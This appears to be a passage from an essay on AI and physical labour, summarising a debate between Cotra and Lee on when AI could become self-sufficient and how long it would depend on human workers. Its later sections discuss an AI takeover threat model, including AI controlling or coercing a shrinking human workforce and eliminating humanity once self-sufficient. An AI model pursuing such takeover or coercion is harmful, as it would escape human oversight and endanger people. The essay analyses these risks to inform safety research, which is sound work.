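Political power depends more on physical work. Binder argues that governments have had to listen to their citizens partly because they needed them as taxpayers and soldiers, and that full automation would end this need. Automating only cognitive work would end only part of it. A government could replace its clerks, analysts and censors with AI, but it would still depend on police officers, soldiers and power-station crews, who can refuse orders. Office workers would lose their taxable wages and much of their influence earlier than these workers.

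### Self-sufficient AI

Some outcomes require machines that can do all the physical work. Cotra defines a self-sufficient AI population as one that could make copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. It would have to repair power lines and cooling systems, and eventually mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new data centers. She chose this milestone partly because it is concrete, and partly because an AI that killed everyone before reaching it would also destroy itself.

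Whether AI runs physical infrastructure depends on deployment as well as ability. AI might be capable of running every power station but unable to do so because people had never given it the robots. Cotra doubts that this gap between ability and deployment would last more than a couple of years in the AI industry, because companies that make AI and chips would automate as fast as they could.

She thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. In 2026 Asterisk published her debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

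Cotra and Lee disagree first about what holds robots back. Cotra thinks it is mostly their control systems, which AI progress should improve. Lee is more concerned about durability. A robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week isn't worth having, however good its software is, whereas a human body works for decades and heals itself. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots. At ten million robots a year, the top of Denain and Rivière's plausible range for 2030, building 100 million would take ten years. If production doubled every year from that level, it would take less than four. Lee's estimate is reasonable if people build the factories, but probably too long if robots help build them.

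Lee also doubts that AI would know enough. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Much of the industry's knowledge is tacit. Nobody has written down, for example, which settings stop a particular machine from failing. Cotra answers that companies will have trained AI on this work long before then because it is profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could learn the rest by trial and error. Lee questions whether it would be profitable, since the routine work in chip plants is probably automated already and people are there mainly to fix problems. But demand for AI chips exceeds supply, and a shortage of trained workers makes it harder to open plants in new countries, so chip makers have a strong reason to capture what their technicians know. Tacit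 knowledge seems a weaker obstacle than durability, at least in the industries that AI companies care about most. The obstacle could last longer at obscure suppliers whose skills nobody has thought to record.

Lee's strongest argument concerns the last 1% of tasks. He expects companies to use specialized robots for 95% to 99% of a job and hire a person for the rest, because that is cheaper than making a robot that can do everything. The remaining tasks are also spread across many places. Somebody has to be at a particular mine in Chile when a machine jams, and somebody else has to crawl under a building to connect a cable. An employer can keep hiring people for these tasks indefinitely, but a self-sufficient AI population would have to do them without people.

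Cotra also answers that AI might not need conventional robots. Superintelligent systems could direct people and machines in laboratories to develop tiny, partly biological machines that reproduce themselves. Lee accepts that a sufficiently intelligent system would probably find some such method but thinks it could take decades. He compares the problem to building a bird. Engineers have made aircraft that outperform birds in many ways, but they are nowhere near making one that can land on a branch and match a bird's efficiency. There is very little evidence about this route, so it does more to make the forecast more uncertain than to support an early date.

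Both say they would change their minds if humanoids improved faster or slower than they expect. Lee would watch the robots' number, cost and ease of repair, and says a rapid increase in cheap, reliable robots would count against his view even if their hands were poor. By that standard, the evidence from 2026 is mixed. Shipments more than tripled and prices fell, but few of the robots did physical labor, and Tesla was still struggling to make hands that last.

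### How long AI would depend on people

AI's dependence on human workers would probably shrink gradually. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems rely on the work of tens of millions of people. She thinks thousands might one day be enough, alongside millions of robots, while Lee thinks the scattered tasks would still require far more people. Both expect an intermediate stage in which people with cameras and earpieces do physical work using expertise supplied by AI. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything at a reasonable cost.

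The number of people AI depends on matters for safety because a few thousand workers could be bribed, coerced or persuaded, while millions would be hard to control. Cutting that number from 30 million to 3,000 would take just over 13 halvings, or about 27 years at one halving every two years. The number might not fall steadily, or at all for a while. For example, if automation removed 90% of the human work behind each AI system while the number of systems grew tenfold, AI would depend on as many people as before.

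Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and stay in control while still relying on human workers, much as human rulers have always relied on people who did not choose them. Workers could use this reliance as leverage only if they knew what their work supported and could coordinate to stop work. Cotra would like researchers to identify which tasks in mines, power stations and chip plants still need a person, and to track how the number of these tasks changes.
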